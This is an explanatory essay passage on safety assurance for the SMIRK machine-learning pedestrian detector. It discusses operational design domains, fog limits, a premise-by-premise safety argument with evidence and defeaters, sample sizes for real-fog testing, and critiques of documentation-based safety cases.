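SMIRK's safety argument relies heavily on the simulator and the narrow operational design domain. The team doesn't have to show that synthetic images resemble real ones, because the system operates only in the simulator, or that any corruption represents another kind of weather, because the weather is always clear. They acknowledge that the arguments about data and deployment would change the most for a real car.

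### Keeping the car inside a narrow domain

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that engineers need a stated ODD to assess risk, because otherwise there are too many possible uses to analyse. A narrow ODD also makes the coverage claim easier to support. A manufacturer that excludes fog doesn't need evidence that the car can detect objects in fog. However, fog can form during a journey, so the manufacturer still has to show that the car will recognise it and respond safely.

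SMIRK has no reliable way to do this. Its anomaly detector runs only after the pedestrian detector has found someone. If fog hides a person from the pedestrian detector, the anomaly detector never runs and the driver gets no warning.

An earlier version of the anomaly detector examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog. Borg and colleagues dropped it because it could not distinguish the geometric shapes from people, and limited the check to the area around the detected object. A real car could run both versions, using the whole image to recognise bad weather and the smaller area to reject unfamiliar objects. Without the whole-image check, SMIRK depends on the driver to notice fog. Relying on the driver is more reasonable for a system that only assists with braking than for one that drives the car.

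A car needs measurable limits to recognise the edge of its ODD. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, define such limits for a car that parks itself. They divide fog into five bands by visibility, with the thickest below 60 metres and the next from 60 to 244 metres. While the car is moving, a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on each other, combines the measured conditions with evidence about the data, the model and the tests. It estimates how safely the object detector is working and how uncertain that estimate is. The safety case can then include a claim for the car to check continuously.

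A program can also refine the limits of the ODD by learning rules from simulated drives. One published rule of this kind looks wrong. At speeds above about 57 km/h in heavy rain, it places conditions inside the ODD if visibility is at most 2,615 metres, and outside it if visibility is better. A program can learn such a rule by chance if it has few examples of that combination, so an engineer should check that learned limits make physical sense before a car relies on them.

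### The argument for fog, written out

Suppose the manufacturer of the pedestrian detector decides to include fog with a visibility of 60 metres or more. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 21 metres. The manufacturer asks for detection at 30 metres, to leave a margin. The main claim has two parts:

1. On town roads at up to 50 km/h, in fog with a visibility of at least 60 metres, the detector finds at least 95% of the people within 30 metres.
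2. In thicker fog, the car slows down or stops before it reaches anyone it cannot detect in time.

| Premise | What it means for fog | Evidence needed | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The list is complete | The tests include fog and what comes with it, such as dusk, headlamp glare and wet glass, alone and together | The ODD, a hazard analysis of the camera, and logs of foggy drives | A foggy drive reveals an effect that is not on the list, such as mist on the inside of the windscreen |
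| 2. Tested corruptions stand for untested ones | Uniform fog can stand for patchy fog | A measurement of how much robustness carries over from one to the other | The detector passes in uniform fog but misses people when a low bank of fog hides their legs |
| 3. Corruptions resemble real conditions | Synthetic fog removes as much contrast as real fog at each distance | Photographs of test panels at known distances, with a visibility meter beside the camera | The program reduces camera noise along with contrast, so people are too easy to find |
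| 4. Test results predict real results | A detector that passes in synthetic fog also finds people in real fog | Tests of this detector on people in real fog | The real fog was thinner than the limit in the claim |
| 5. Results hold between tested points | The detector doesn't fail at a visibility between two tests | Confidence scores at closely spaced visibilities, with extra tests where they change quickly | Recall drops sharply at a visibility nobody tested |
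| 6. The rest is rare or caught | Fog below 60 metres is rare, or the car recognises it in time | Weather records, and timed tests of the monitor in real fog | The monitor recognises the synthetic fog used to develop it, but reacts too late to a real fog bank |

Premise 4 needs the most direct evidence, because the published correlation between synthetic and real fog is weak. The test in real fog can be fairly small. If the detector finds all 59 independently sampled people, the team can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 95%. The same claim needs 93 people if the detector misses one, and 181 if it misses four. The result applies only to the kind of fog sampled, so the team needs a separate sample for each kind it wants to make a claim about, such as fog by day and fog at night.

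Real fog close to the limit is the hardest to find. Suppose the team has recorded plenty of people at a visibility of 150 metres but hardly any at 60. It can first compare synthetic and real results at 150 metres and, if they agree, use synthetic fog to extend the claim to 60 metres, relying on premises 3 and 5. This is easier to defend than using synthetic tests alone, because it starts from real evidence in nearby conditions. The extension becomes less certain as the fog gets thicker, so even a few real recordings near 60 metres would be valuable.

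For premise 6, slowing down can more than make up for thicker fog. At 30 km/h, the same car stops in about 9 metres, and in fog with a visibility of 40 metres, a person 9 metres away keeps about half of their contrast. At 50 km/h in the thinner fog of the main claim, a person at the stopping distance of 21 metres keeps only about 35%. The benefit depends on the car slowing down before it reaches the person, so the safety case should include the monitor's reaction time.

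Some defeaters are easier to answer than others. The team can add mist on the windscreen to the list and test it within days, and the camera noise is also easy to correct. Low banks of fog are harder, because the program needs the height of every point in the scene as well as its distance. If the team can't simulate them well, it can collect real examples, make the monitor slow the car whenever fog is uneven, or record the defeater as open.

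An assessor should also consider the premises together, because six chapters that each look convincing don't necessarily make a convincing safety case. If each of the six premises had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only about 74%. In practice the premises are not independent, and a direct test in real fog makes several of them less important.

### Does a complete file show that the tests were adequate?

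Critics object that a safety case can document a process without showing that the result is adequate, since engineers can produce every required document and still choose the wrong tests. SMIRK has all 34 items that AMLAS prescribes, yet its requirement to detect 93% of people comes from an example in AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues included to illustrate what a requirement looks like. Borg and colleagues checked the figure in a feasibility study and in simulated drives, but they didn't derive it from an acceptable collision rate. Their safety case therefore shows that the detector meets the requirement, but not that detecting 93% of people is safe.

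Khlaaf warns that misusing terms for compliance with safety standards can mislead people about what a system has achieved and create a false sense of safety. For example, a buyer might take "developed in line with ISO 21448" to mean that the car can handle fog, even though the manufacturer may have excluded fog from the ODD.

The usual reply is that a written argument exposes assumptions that others can challenge, and SMIRK also supports this reply. Borg and colleagues state that their 25 pedestrian scenarios cover every pair of conditions. But the scenarios use six human figures and five walking directions, which make 30 pairs, and each scenario can contain only one of them, so 25 scenarios cannot cover them all. The published list contains 21 of these pairs, and the child walking straight towards the car is among those missing. People outside the project can find this error only because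 the team published the whole list instead of just reporting that the system passed its pairwise tests.

The reply is convincing only when someone independent reads the argument closely and has access to the evidence. Borg and colleagues relied on peer review of their paper to check the safety case, which still contains the mistake about pairs and the two conflicting limits. Manufacturers rarely allow even that much scrutiny. For example, the public file on Tesla's system is heavily redacted. An assessor with full access could ask a separate team to search for defeaters, and judge the safety case partly by how many serious ones that team finds.

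A safety case can also become out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that a traditional safety case stays largely valid until the next design change, while AI systems may change often. They propose linking claims to continuous measurements and having independent bodies check each version. They are mainly concerned with generative AI, where the correct answer can be unclear and an outside supplier may change the model without notice. A pedestrian detector has fewer of these problems, because people can usually establish whether someone was in the road and the manufacturer can control updates.

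Each round of training produces a different network, and the old results in fog may not apply to it. The team can repeat the synthetic tests overnight, but it can't produce real fog on demand. It can instead run the new detector on stored recordings of real fog, as long as the camera hasn't changed. The team should keep some of these recordings hidden from the developers, as AMLAS requires for verification data, and add new ones each winter.
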